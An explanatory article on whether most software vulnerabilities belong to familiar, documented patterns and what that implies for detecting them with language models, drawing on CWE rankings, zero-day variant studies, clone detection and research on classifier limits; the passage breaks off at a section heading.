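# Are most software security bugs familiar patterns? What that means for finding them with language models

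## What does it mean to call a security bug "in-distribution"?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take control of the machine running it. Engineers have searched for vulnerabilities by hand and with automatic tools for decades. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and source code, now do a growing share of this work. People often explain the models' ability to find vulnerabilities by saying that most are old mistakes in new places. Programmers repeat the same errors, researchers write them up, and the write-ups end up in the models' training data. In machine learning terms, most security bugs would then be "in-distribution". The term has a fairly exact meaning in statistics, but people who apply it to a bug may mean that its type is well known, that the code around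 it looks ordinary, or that somebody has already published the bug itself.

### Vulnerabilities, records and weakness classes

The security industry relies on two public catalogues with similar names. In CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), each entry is the public record of one specific vulnerability, numbered so that a vendor and a customer can be sure they are discussing the same one. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of mistake. Each entry is a weakness class, such as "use after free", in which a program goes on using memory it has already given back. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains CWE, released version 5.0 in October 2026 with 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026).

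MITRE (2009) described a weakness as a general type of developer error, whatever the context, that can become a vulnerability once it is in deployed software where attackers may reach it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses" that somebody can exploit. By that definition, practically every vulnerability belongs to some type, so calling a bug an instance of a known class conveys little unless we know how narrow the class is. CWE has several levels. "Improper access control" is at the top and covers a very wide range of mistakes, while the entries beneath it narrow until they concern one particular technology. A new bug can fit a broad entry without matching any of the narrow ones.

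The plainest memory error in the catalogue is a copy with no length check. MITRE's *CWE-120* illustrates it with a C function much like this one:

```c
void manipulate_string(char *string) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, string);
}
```

The function sets aside 24 bytes and then copies the caller's text into them until it reaches the marker that ends the text. It never checks whether the text fits. The marker also takes up a byte, so any text of 24 characters or more runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites whatever lies next to it in memory. This is a memory-safety bug, meaning a read or write outside the memory that a program may use at that moment. Researchers started calling this kind of bug the "classic" buffer overflow between about 1995 and 2005, to distinguish it from subtler related bugs, and by then they had known about unchecked copies for decades.

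A quite different mistake appears in MITRE's *CWE-639*, whose example is a database lookup in C#. A web request handler in Python with the same flaw might read:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    return db.fetch("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", invoice_id)
```

The handler checks that the visitor has logged in, and the question mark in the query stops an attacker from inserting database commands into the request (SQL injection, a different weakness class). But the handler never checks who owns the invoice. Even if the website shows customers a list of only their own invoices, a customer who requests another invoice number will get somebody else's. Adding a condition on the record's owner to the query would fix this.

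The Python handler breaks an invariant, a rule that a program must always obey and that often nobody has written down. Here, the rule is that only an invoice's owner may read it, and breaking it doesn't crash the program or corrupt memory. A bug that breaks an invariant but need not cause a crash is called a logic bug, and MITRE groups this entry with "business logic errors". The dangerous operation in the C function is visible in the code, whereas the Python handler's fault is a missing line, which readers will notice only if they know that invoices are private.

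### How people and programs search

No search method can be complete. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether some path leads to an exploitable state. Practical tools therefore approximate. Static analysis examines code without running it, typically by tracing whether outside data can reach a risky operation. MITRE says it can also find some missing ownership checks. Fuzzing runs a program on masses of generated inputs to make it fail.

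A fuzzer needs an oracle, which is an automatic check that tells whether a suspected bug is real. A crash is a good oracle for the unchecked copy, since a long enough input will often crash the program. The invoice handler has no ready-made oracle because it returns a well-formed invoice and reports success. Only a test that specifies who should own which invoice could detect the bug.

A detector is any system that reports vulnerabilities in code. Learned detectors come in two main forms. A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled code to classify snippets as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". An agent is a language model that reads files, runs tools and tests its guesses over many steps. Its tools can include fuzzers, static analysis and oracles.

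Researchers score detectors on recall, precision, and F1. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and a detector files 50 reports, 40 of them correct. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is about 0.53.

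### Training distributions and how they shift

A classifier for security bugs takes a piece of code, x, and predicts its label, y, which is 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "not vulnerable". In effect, it estimates P(y|x), the probability of the label given the code. Its labelled training examples come from some mix of projects, programming styles and kinds of bug, described by a probability distribution P(x, y) called the training distribution. New cases are in-distribution if they come from the same mix and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Strictly, these terms apply to a whole collection of cases, so calling a single bug in-distribution is shorthand for saying that bugs like it would appear reasonably often in the training mix.

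Distribution shift is any change in the mix between training and use. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y),

and each of the three standard shifts changes one factor while leaving its partner alone.

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the rule for labeling them, P(y|x). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A similar case for code would be a classifier trained on an operating system kernel and then used on a web browser. An unchecked copy is a bug in both, but the classifier was trained on little code that looks like the browser's.

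Statisticians can partly correct for a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. If q(x) is the distribution in training and p(x) the distribution in use, they can weight each training example by p(x)/q(x), so that examples more common in use than in training count for more. This works only if every kind of input that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training. Where q(x) is zero, there is no training example to weight. So code can be mildly unfamiliar, when the training mix contains a little of it, or severely unfamiliar, when the mix contains none.

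**Label shift** changes the class frequencies, P(y), but not P(x|y), so vulnerable code looks the same as before but becomes rarer or more common. This can greatly reduce a detector's precision even when its error rates on vulnerable and safe code stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On a test set that is half vulnerable, its precision is 90%. On 10,000 functions of which 100 are vulnerable, it catches 90 of those and raises 990 false alarms, so only about one report in twelve is real.

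**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), which means the same input should now get a different label. The textbook's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies by region in the United States. The invoice handler is a closer example, because the same four lines of Python are correct on a company's internal site where every employee may read every invoice. The label depends on a rule about who may see what, and the code, x, doesn't include that rule. In the extreme case, all the labels flip while the inputs stay the same, and nobody can detect the change from the inputs alone.

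Security data also have a version of this problem because labels change over time. Before somebody discovers a vulnerability, the vulnerable code is labeled safe, and the repaired version that will later serve as a training example of safe code does not yet exist. Discovery changes the label, although the code was just as vulnerable before. Most datasets hide this because they label old code using present knowledge. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) rebuilt four datasets year by year, trained five models only on what people knew at each date, and tested them on the following year's labels. The researchers expected performance to improve as the data accumulated, but it rose and fell with no consistent trend.

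### Familiar class, familiar code, familiar bug

The textbook definitions assume that we know what x is and what the training mix contained. This is easy enough for a trained classifier, whose training set is a finite list of labelled functions. But a large language model is trained on a good part of the public internet, and outsiders rarely know exactly which part. Vulnerabilities also appear in that data as code, CVE records, conference talks and blog posts. Calling a bug "in-distribution" for such a model can therefore mean three different things.

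The *class* of bug may be familiar, meaning that the training data contain many examples and explanations of this type of mistake, though none from the program in question.

The *code* may be familiar, meaning that the training data contain programs with similar libraries, idioms and structure. This kind of familiarity need not involve bugs, since a model may have been trained on thousands of invoice handlers, most of them correct.

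The specific *bug* may also be familiar, because the training data contain its CVE record, its fix or someone's account of it. A test that uses such bugs is contaminated and may measure memory instead of skill. A rough safeguard is to use only bugs published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Training on the vulnerable code alone is a weaker form of familiarity. If a popular open-source library has an undiscovered flaw, a model trained on that library has seen the flawed code, but with nothing to identify it as flawed.

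The C function above is familiar in all three senses because MITRE has published it, with commentary, as an example of unsafe string copying. If the same mistake were in the firmware of a printer whose maker wrote its own copying routine, gave it an opaque name and never released the source, only the class would be familiar. Finding the bug would require recognizing that the routine does what `strcpy` does.

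If the Python handler is in the private code of a small web shop built on a popular framework, the class of bug is familiar and the code is extremely familiar, but the individual bug is new to everyone. The familiar code may not help much in finding the bug, because near-identical handlers serve blog posts or product pages, which anyone may read, and those need no ownership check. One can also imagine the reverse of the printer example, in which the code is very familiar because many companies have copied it, but nobody has yet described the type of flaw.

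Variants are an intermediate case. A variant is a vulnerability with the same root cause as an earlier one, either in another place or left over after an incomplete fix. A model trained on a description of the earlier bug has an example much closer to the variant than a general description of the bug class, though not the variant itself.

Researchers can test some of these senses separately. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) collected 8,065 patched pairs, each a piece of vulnerable C or C++ code and its repaired version, all from memory- and resource-safety classes. They discarded any pair in which either half duplicated another snippet. Then they held back several groups of test cases from training. One group came from whole projects, including the database PostgreSQL. Another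 contained vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024. A third contained familiar weakness classes but a type of fix that was withheld from training, which the researchers identified by clustering the changed lines of each patch. A comparison group contained new bugs with types of fix that did occur in training.

Accuracy fell most sharply on the unfamiliar projects, but the 2024 vulnerabilities lay farthest from the training data by the researchers' measure of distance inside the model. A model therefore does not always do worst on the cases farthest from its training data. For CWE-119, the broad entry for memory-buffer errors that includes the unchecked copy, the researchers used 104 clusters. They set that number according to the size of the class, but it still gives an idea of how varied the bugs can be in a class that a model is said to "know". The researchers removed duplicates only from the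 data they assembled. Both of the models they adapted had already trained on large amounts of other code, which may have included some of these bugs.

### The claim and the colleague who disagreed

The best-known recent statement of the claim is *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026), by Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. Ptacek forecasts that agents will soon do much, perhaps most, of the field's high-impact work. Ptacek argues that before a leading model is given any task, it already encodes dense associations across the world's source code and "the complete library of documented 'bug classes'". The essay's central sentence describes finding vulnerabilities as matching code against known bug classes and then "constraint-solving for reachability and exploitability", which means working out whether an attacker can reach the flaw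 and use it.

The C function illustrates both halves of the sentence. Matching the class means noticing that `strcpy` writes into a fixed buffer with no check, which takes a competent reader a second or so. Solving for reachability means finding out whether an outsider can get a text of 24 characters or more to that line. If the only caller takes the text from a web form and rejects anything over 20 characters, the conditions contradict each other and the weakness is not a vulnerability, at least until someone edits the form. If a second caller, three files away, reads the text from a network packet and checks nothing, an outsider can trigger the overflow. Exploitability then depends on whether the overwritten memory gives an attacker anything useful. In the invoice handler, reachability is easy to establish because any logged-in customer can reach the query. The harder part is recognising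 that a check should be there.

Ptacek thinks that language models are unusually good at both halves. He adds that the outcome of an attempted exploit is easy to test and that an agent never gets bored. Because human experts are few and do get bored, he argues, much of the world's software has been safe mainly because no expert took the time to examine it. He says researchers spent a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles", such as learning how font libraries lay out their data in memory, because fonts were a way into browsers. Part of the evidence is the work of Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, who simply has a model start from each source file of a project in turn.

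The argument extends beyond memory errors. Ptacek recalls a flaw in the web framework Rails from a dozen or so years ago. Rails accepted request parameters in a format called YAML, the YAML code created whatever objects a request specified, and the start-up code of those objects could let an attacker run commands on the server. Each of these details had existed for a long time before anybody combined them. Ptacek thinks a model trained on all the open-source web frameworks already contains the details and only needs to be prompted. This is a stronger claim than the one about `strcpy`, because the model must combine familiar parts in a way nobody has written down.

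CSET puts the underlying observation more cautiously. It says that most security issues discovered each year are variants or instances of earlier patterns and that new classes are uncommon, so a model that mostly reflects its training data may be well suited to finding them. But it adds that pattern matching alone will not automate the work, and that bugs in complex business logic are among the hard ones for automatic tools. CSET's claim about classes of bugs doesn't imply that the code around the next bug will look familiar, and Ptacek's argument depends on models handling that code too.

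Ptacek put the forecast to veteran researchers, and none disputed its direction. One doubted that it would be so easy, because layered defences make a flaw hard to exploit even when an agent has found it. Another, whom Ptacek calls "the smartest vulnerability researcher I know", raised an objection about familiarity. This researcher agrees that agents will produce working attacks on more or less everything, but considers those attacks a product of settled science, "variations on well-documented themes". Much of what the best researchers do has never been documented, and it is not yet clear whether agents can work it out for themselves.

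The colleague accepts that the finds are familiar and infers a limit from this, one that concerns technique rather than bug class. A use-after-free belongs to a thoroughly documented class, but only a few people may know how to find or exploit one in a particular browser, and they have no reason to publish. Ptacek grants that this leaves room for human researchers at the very top of the field, and finds that reassuring. The reply is that most exploit development is not new science, and that in those 15 years of paid work "the most impactful findings tended to be the boring ones".

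## How much do security bugs repeat?

Ptacek and the colleague disagree about how far agents will get, but both assume that most vulnerabilities are of documented kinds. CVE records provide a way to check this assumption, because they usually include a CWE label for the type of mistake behind the bug. Researchers have also tracked much closer repetition, in which a bug returns after its fix or spreads to other projects through copied code.

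### The most common weakness classes

The CWE Top 25 is a yearly ranking of weakness classes. The newest edition, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), draws on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. A class's place depends on how many records carry its label and on how severe those vulnerabilities are on average. Severity comes from CVSS, a standard industry score out of 10. As MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, the team rescales both numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

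score = 100 × (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min) × (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min)

Here n is the number of records for the class, s is their average severity, and the subscripts mark the lowest and highest values in the dataset. Severity can change the score a lot. In MITRE's *2019 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019), the broad class for memory-buffer errors had 3,545 records with an average severity of about 8.0, and it scored 75.56. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, had nearly as many records (3,430), but their average severity was about 5.8, so it scored 45.69.

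Cross-site scripting ranks first on the 2025 list, followed by SQL injection, cross-site request forgery (in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request), and missing authorization. The 25 classes received 28,336 labels, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Because one record can carry several labels, these classes cover at most 73% of the records. MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp" Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports that the next fifteen classes received only 3,199 labels, although 571 classes appear in the data.

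Records are unevenly distributed even within the Top 25. Helme (2026), in *XSS ranked #1 top threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, counted 7,303 records for cross-site scripting. Helme's counts for all 25 classes add up to 27,316, and the four leading classes make up about 55% of that total. Datasets that researchers build from such records to train classifiers can inherit this imbalance.

Nineteen of the 25 classes were also in the 2024 Top 25. Four of the other six are new only because MITRE changed how it counts. For example, the "classic" buffer overflow, the mistake in the C function's unchecked copy, came third in 2011 and is now eleventh. It had no rank in 2024 because MITRE was counting it under a broader class. The invoice handler's class, one of the remaining two, rose from 30th to 24th.

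MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) names 15 classes that were on every list from 2019 to 2023. Eleven of them were on the 2024 and 2025 lists too. Joe Jarzombek (2025) pointed out on a CWE mailing list that five of the 2025 classes were also on the original 2009 list. Vulnerability researchers drew up that first list by consensus, without a scoring formula, so these five did not recur just because of one method of ranking.

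All this is good evidence for familiarity in the first sense, that the class of bug is familiar. Any large collection of writing about security will include a lot about cross-site scripting. But the rankings contain no information about the programs the bugs occurred in, so they can't show that the code is familiar, let alone the individual bug.

### The classes that attackers use

Many published vulnerabilities are never used in a known attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of those that are, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) uses the Top 25 formula to rank the classes of the 182 records that are in both the Top 25 dataset and CISA's catalogue. The resulting order differs considerably from the Top 25. The table below combines MITRE's ranks and exploited counts with Helme's counts of published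 records, which may not cover exactly the same months.

| Weakness class | Rank, all records | Rank, exploited | Published records | Exploited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7,303 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | outside top 10 | 3,758 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | outside top 10 | 1,682 | 0 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | outside top 10 | 2,190 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 | 500 | 12 |
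| Use after free | 7 | 2 | 642 | 14 |
| OS command injection | 9 | 1 | 748 | 20 |
| Missing authentication | 21 | 4 | 356 | 11 |

By these counts, about one in a thousand recorded cross-site scripting bugs has been used in a known attack, compared with about one in 37 for operating-system command injection, which lets an attacker run commands of their choosing on a machine. MITRE suggests several reasons for such differences, including that code scanners find some classes easily, which inflates their numbers among published records, and that attackers prefer bugs that let them run code.

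Seven of the Top 25 classes have no exploited record, including the classes of the bugs in the C function and the invoice handler. Bugs in these classes may still have been exploited. Monitoring tools can easily miss an attack that uses a missing ownership check, because it may consist of well-formed requests from a logged-in user. Analysts may also file a memory error under a closely related class. The counts are small enough that a few new labels could reorder the lower half of the exploited top ten.

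Still, nine of the ten leading exploited classes are also in the Top 25, so attackers too mostly exploit old types of mistake. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue fall into the "stubborn" classes. This figure depends heavily on which classes count as stubborn. Missing authentication is a well-documented mistake and ranks fourth among exploited classes, but it isn't on MITRE's stubborn list, so the remaining 58.5% also includes familiar mistakes.

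Some of the repetition in the catalogue comes from attackers reusing old bugs, which has little to do with finding bugs. According to SecurityWeek (2026), CISA's additions in 2025 included 94 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 or earlier, one of them a Microsoft Office flaw with a 2007 identifier. Slow patching lets attackers keep using such bugs without having to discover new ones.

### Old bugs that come back

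A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix for it. Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers at Google, has studied how many of these are variants of earlier bugs. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were "closely related" to vulnerabilities that were already public. Stone (2022) classed at least nine of the 18 zero-days counted up to 15 June 2022 as variants of bugs that vendors had already patched. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* put the figure for all of 2022 at 17 of 41, or 41%.

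TechTarget (2023) reported that about a fifth of the 2022 zero-days were variants of earlier zero-days, seven from 2021 and one from 2020. One example is Follina, a Windows flaw that SC Media's *2022 zero days dominated by old vulnerability variants* (2022) traces to a 2021 zero-day in MSHTML, a Microsoft component for displaying web pages. In a separate post, Stone (2022) describes a flaw in the Safari browser that Apple fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers exploited in 2022.

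The rise from 25% to 41% may not be a real trend. Stone's wording changed from "closely related" to "variants", and vendors became more open about attacks on their products, which changed the set of cases outsiders could study. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) also says that no one can know what share of zero-days escapes notice, because attackers don't report what they use. Defenders who have studied one attack may also be quicker to recognise its variant, which would raise the measured share of variants.

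These counts are still much stronger evidence than a shared CWE label, because a variant shares the root cause of one particular earlier bug. They come close to supporting the third sense of familiarity, in which the individual bug is familiar, at least where someone has published the earlier root cause in enough detail. A large minority of the detected bugs were reworkings of old ones, even though the attackers were capable enough to obtain zero-days. But 24 of the 41 zero-days in 2022 were not variants of any bug that Google could identify, and a variant may still need a new technique to exploit. Some agents now search for variants deliberately.

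### Copied code

Bugs repeat most literally when programmers copy a flawed function from another project. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017) cites estimates that 5–10% of the source code in large systems is duplicated, and research showing that flaws spread with copied code but their fixes do not. If the original project fixes the function, the copies stay vulnerable until somebody notices.

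Tools can find such copies without any machine learning. A well-known one is VUDDY, from 2017, which works on C and C++ and compares whole functions. Take two functions that differ only in their names:

```c
/* project A */
void set_title(char *input) { char line[64]; strcpy(line, input); }

/* project B */
void load_name(char *src) { char tmp[64]; strcpy(tmp, src); }

/* the body of either one after normalisation */
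{ char LOCAL[64]; strcpy(LOCAL, PARAM); }
```

Normalisation removes differences in layout and substitutes standard words for names that a programmer could change freely. VUDDY then computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that is identical for identical text. It does this for a collection of functions known to be vulnerable and for every function in the program being examined. According to *On the Effectiveness of Clone Detection for Detecting IoT-related Vulnerable Clones* (2021), VUDDY first looks up a key and then compares hashes only among functions that share it. Filtering by length also saves work. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, reports that VUDDY processes a billion lines of code in under 15 hours and has found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Apache web server and Ubuntu Linux.

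Exact matching is fast but brittle. If project B had made its buffer 65 bytes long, the two hashes would differ and the tool would miss the copy. Normalisation can also erase the difference between a vulnerable function and its repaired version, for instance when the fix only passes a different local variable. The tool then reports the repaired function as vulnerable.

*Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) explains how other tools deal with these problems. ReDeBug takes the lines that a patch deleted, plus a few lines around them, and searches for places where they still appear. MVP extracts one signature from the vulnerable code and another from the patch, and reports a function only if it matches the first but not the second. Code adapted from a tutorial is even harder to find, because developers rewrite it to suit their own programs. The 2017 tutorial study therefore searched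 for the structure of the flawed code instead of using hashes.

*VulCoCo* (2025) reports submitting 400 fixes for copied vulnerable code to 284 open-source projects. Maintainers had merged 75 of them when the paper came out. The rest weren't necessarily false alarms, since a maintainer may ignore a correct fix or have abandoned the project. Copied flaws are widespread, but the count doesn't show what share of all vulnerabilities they make up, because nobody knows how many other flaws those projects contain.

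A close copy of a published flaw is familiar in all three senses. A language model helps least with these copies, because a table of hashes will find many of them. A model would be more useful for finding copies that somebody has rewritten.

### Does a familiar class make an easy bug?

When MITRE introduced its 2019 list, it wrote that the weaknesses on it "are often easy to find and exploit". On its 2023 page about stubborn weaknesses, it called 15 of the same sort "the most challenging weaknesses that exist today". These statements can both be true if individual bugs are easy to find and exploit, but getting a whole industry to stop introducing them is hard. Still, a class's persistence on the list doesn't show that its bugs are easy to find. The class may stay there because programmers keep writing bugs that are easy to find, or because many of its bugs are hard to find and survive until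 release.

Both kinds can occur within one class. Here are two use-after-free bugs in C:

```c
/* first bug */
free(session);
log_event(session->user);

/* second bug */
for (int i = 0; i < list->count; i++)
    list->items[i]->on_close(list);
```

The first example frees `session` and reads from it on the next line. The second loops through a list and calls each item's `on_close` function. The loop is a bug only if one of those functions, which may be in another file and written by another programmer, frees the list, because the loop then reads `list->count` from freed memory. Both bugs are labeled CWE-416, but they have no line of code in common that would identify them.

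Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the fixes for one broad class of memory bugs into 104 clusters, and most classes near the top of the list could probably be subdivided similarly. Some labels are even broader, such as "improper access control", a top-level category in the catalogue that was assigned to 508 bugs in the 2025 data.

The records also contain only vulnerable code. We can use them to estimate how often a vulnerability is cross-site scripting, but finding bugs requires judging whether a given line that prints a visitor's name is vulnerable. That depends partly on how many similar lines are harmless, which the records don't show.

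### Bugs that nobody recorded

A vulnerability gets a CVE record only after somebody has found it. MITRE warned in 2019 that most researchers and tools are very good at finding certain weaknesses and don't find others, so its ranking under-represents the ones they miss. The size of this effect can be large. If a share p of all existing bugs are of familiar kinds, and searchers find a fraction f of these and a fraction g of the rest, the familiar share among records is

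pf / (pf + (1 − p)g).

Suppose half of all bugs are familiar, and searchers find 50% of the familiar ones and 5% of the others. Then about 91% of recorded bugs will be familiar. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that most recorded bugs can be familiar even when many unusual bugs exist.

MITRE's own history offers some examples. Null pointer dereference, in which a program follows a pointer that leads nowhere, was absent from the 2011 list and came 14th in 2019. The team thought the likely reason was that more people were using fuzzing, which is good at provoking such crashes. It also thought that better detection after Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, might have helped to raise out-of-bounds reads to fifth place. In neither case need programmers have changed their habits. (The 2011 list also rested on surveys and interviews,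 so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

CVE records also typically don't cover flaws in online services, in software an organisation wrote for itself, or in code that developers fixed before release. A flaw in the invoice handler on a small shop's private website would probably never get a record, however common the mistake is. MITRE adds that its counts are skewed towards coding errors over design errors, because one web application may contain dozens of cross-site scripting bugs but only one badly chosen encryption method.

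The labels may also be wrong or imprecise. For the 2025 list, automatic checks flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the total, as candidates for relabelling. Some had labels that were too abstract, and others had descriptions that pointed to a different class. The organisations that had published the records responded about 2,459 of them, and MITRE's team reviewed a selection of the rest. A language model suggested more precise labels, which the reviewers didn't always accept. Publishers supplied labels for 67% of records, up from 53% the year before. Some records don't contain enough detail for a precise label. In 2019 the team identified at least 2,600 of these among about 25,000 records.

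Labelling can also hide new kinds of bug. An analyst who finds one has to choose the nearest existing class or none. The 2019 review looked for records that described a mistake clearly but had no suitable entry in the catalogue. MITRE's rankings before 2025 also used a simplified set of 130 classes. Before ranking, MITRE replaced any label outside the set with the nearest broader class in it, or discarded the label if there was none. When MITRE stopped doing this in 2025, the data showed 571 classes.

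## What exactly does a detector have to predict?

CVE records describe bugs that somebody has already found, but a detector starts with code that nobody has judged yet. Researchers have defined the detector's task in three different ways, and a model can do badly at one and well at another.

| Task | Input | Output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A piece of code, usually one function | "Vulnerable" or "safe" | The deciding facts may be elsewhere in the program |
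| Anomaly detection | A line of code and its surroundings | A score for how unusual the line is | Unusual code is mostly correct, and common code can be wrong |
| Search | A runnable program and an oracle | An input that breaks the program's security | Finding nothing does not show that the program is safe |

### Labelling a function

Most academic work treats detection as classification. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% of them define the task as deciding whether a given function contains a security flaw. This format is convenient because every published fix supplies a vulnerable function and a repaired one. But Risse, Liu and Böhme doubted that the text of a function is usually enough to tell.

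One of their examples comes from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library. The relevant part does roughly this:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0) return -1;
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

If a caller passes zero for `num_splits`, the program divides by zero and crashes. Nothing in the function prevents this, but if every caller checks for zero first, there is no vulnerability.

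To find out how common such cases are, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the functions, their patches and any CVE reports. Only 151 of the 300 functions contained the vulnerability, and for all 151 the reviewers needed information from outside the function to confirm it. Usually they needed to know what values callers could pass in, or what some other function did. The team also took 90 functions labelled "safe" and tried to invent a surrounding program in which each would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of them.

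By this strict standard, you can't tell whether the unchecked `strcpy` from earlier is vulnerable just by looking at it, because its callers might reject long text. Some labels also depend on a convention. When either a function or its caller could have made the missing check, the reviewers counted only the called function as vulnerable.

Some vulnerabilities are self-contained. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) built a test set, BenchVul, from vulnerabilities whose fix a reader can understand from one function alone. Seven researchers checked the samples and judged 92% to be genuine, self-contained and correctly classified. But the team had to select these cases from a much larger pool, and used a language model to write more where real examples ran short. Understanding a fix is also easier than finding the flaw without seeing the fix.

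Even when the text of a function doesn't determine the label, a classifier can still estimate a probability. Suppose a function is vulnerable in 30% of the programs that contain it, because the callers in the other 70% check its arguments. From the function alone, a classifier can do no better than answer "safe" every time and be wrong in 30% of cases. In general, its error rate on code x cannot fall below the smaller of P(y=1|x) and P(y=0|x). More training examples of the same kind won't reduce this error, but access to the callers might. A classifier that Risse and colleagues gave only word counts also scored well on two of the three datasets, so high scores on these datasets don't refute the argument.

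### A bug spread over two files

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, illustrate the missing context with CVE-2024-41010, a use-after-free in the networking code of the Linux kernel. The main changes in the repair affect one line in each of two files:

```c
/* include/net/tcx.h */
bool miniq_active;                   /* repaired: u32 miniq_active; */

/* net/sched/sch_ingress.c */
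tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);   /* repaired: tcx_miniq_inc(entry); */
```

A `bool` can only be true or false, while a `u32` holds a whole number. The kernel lets an administrator attach a set of rules to the traffic on a network device, and it keeps a record, `tcx_entry`, that the rule set uses. The field `miniq_active` tracks whether the record is still in use. When the administrator replaces one rule set with another, the kernel prepares the new one before it removes the old one, so for a moment both may need the record. NVD's *CVE-2024-41010 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the values that a counter takes during this sequence. The original flag goes wrong at the third step:

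| Step | Rule sets using the record | Flag | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the first rule set | 1 | true | 1 |
| Prepare its replacement | 2 | true | 2 |
| Remove the first rule set | 1 | **false** | 1 |
| Remove the replacement | 0 | false | 0 |

Once the flag is false, the kernel frees the record, even though the second rule set still needs it. When the kernel later dismantles that rule set, it uses memory it has already freed.

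Read alone, the setup routine in `sch_ingress.c` seems right to mark an entry as active, and the true/false field in `tcx.h` looks ordinary. The bug is visible only to a reader who combines the two and also knows that two rule sets can overlap. One researcher found it, and then two others did independently, according to the patch message that Fastabend (2024) quotes in *RE* while approving the repair. The message traces the mistake to the commit that added this mechanism to the kernel.

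This bug belongs to a very familiar class, and counting users instead of keeping a flag is a standard fix. A classifier could be trained on thousands of examples of both and still fail, because its input doesn't include the header file. For this reason, Zibaeirad and Vieira included the relevant types, macros and interacting functions in their own test samples, but the best model they tested still did barely better than chance.

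### What Rice's theorem rules out

A detector that had the whole kernel, with every header and caller, would still face the limit that Rice's theorem describes. The theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. For any property of this kind that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer for every program. The unchecked copy from earlier, in the function `manipulate_string`, shows why:

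```c
void q(char *input) {
    simulate(P);                 /* safely imitates some program P */
    manipulate_string(input);    /* the unchecked copy */
}
```

The overflow can occur only if the simulation of P finishes. We could therefore use a perfect overflow detector to determine whether any given P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no perfect overflow detector exists.

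The theorem still allows a detector to be right about every program that anybody has actually written and fail only on contrived ones. A detector could also sometimes answer "don't know", or accept one kind of error to avoid the other. For example, some static analysers guarantee that they report every overflow of a certain type, but they also raise false alarms. The theorem sets no minimum error rate on ordinary code, and it gives no reason to expect human reviewers to do better than machines.

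It is harder to establish that a program can never overflow than that it can. If some input causes an overflow, a search that tries every input, with more and more running time for each, will eventually find it, but the search may run forever if there is no such input.

Undecidability is a different problem from missing context. A classifier given only `sch_ingress.c` lacks information that unlimited computing power would not supply. A detector given the whole kernel has that information but may be unable to work out what it implies.

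### False alarms in a large program

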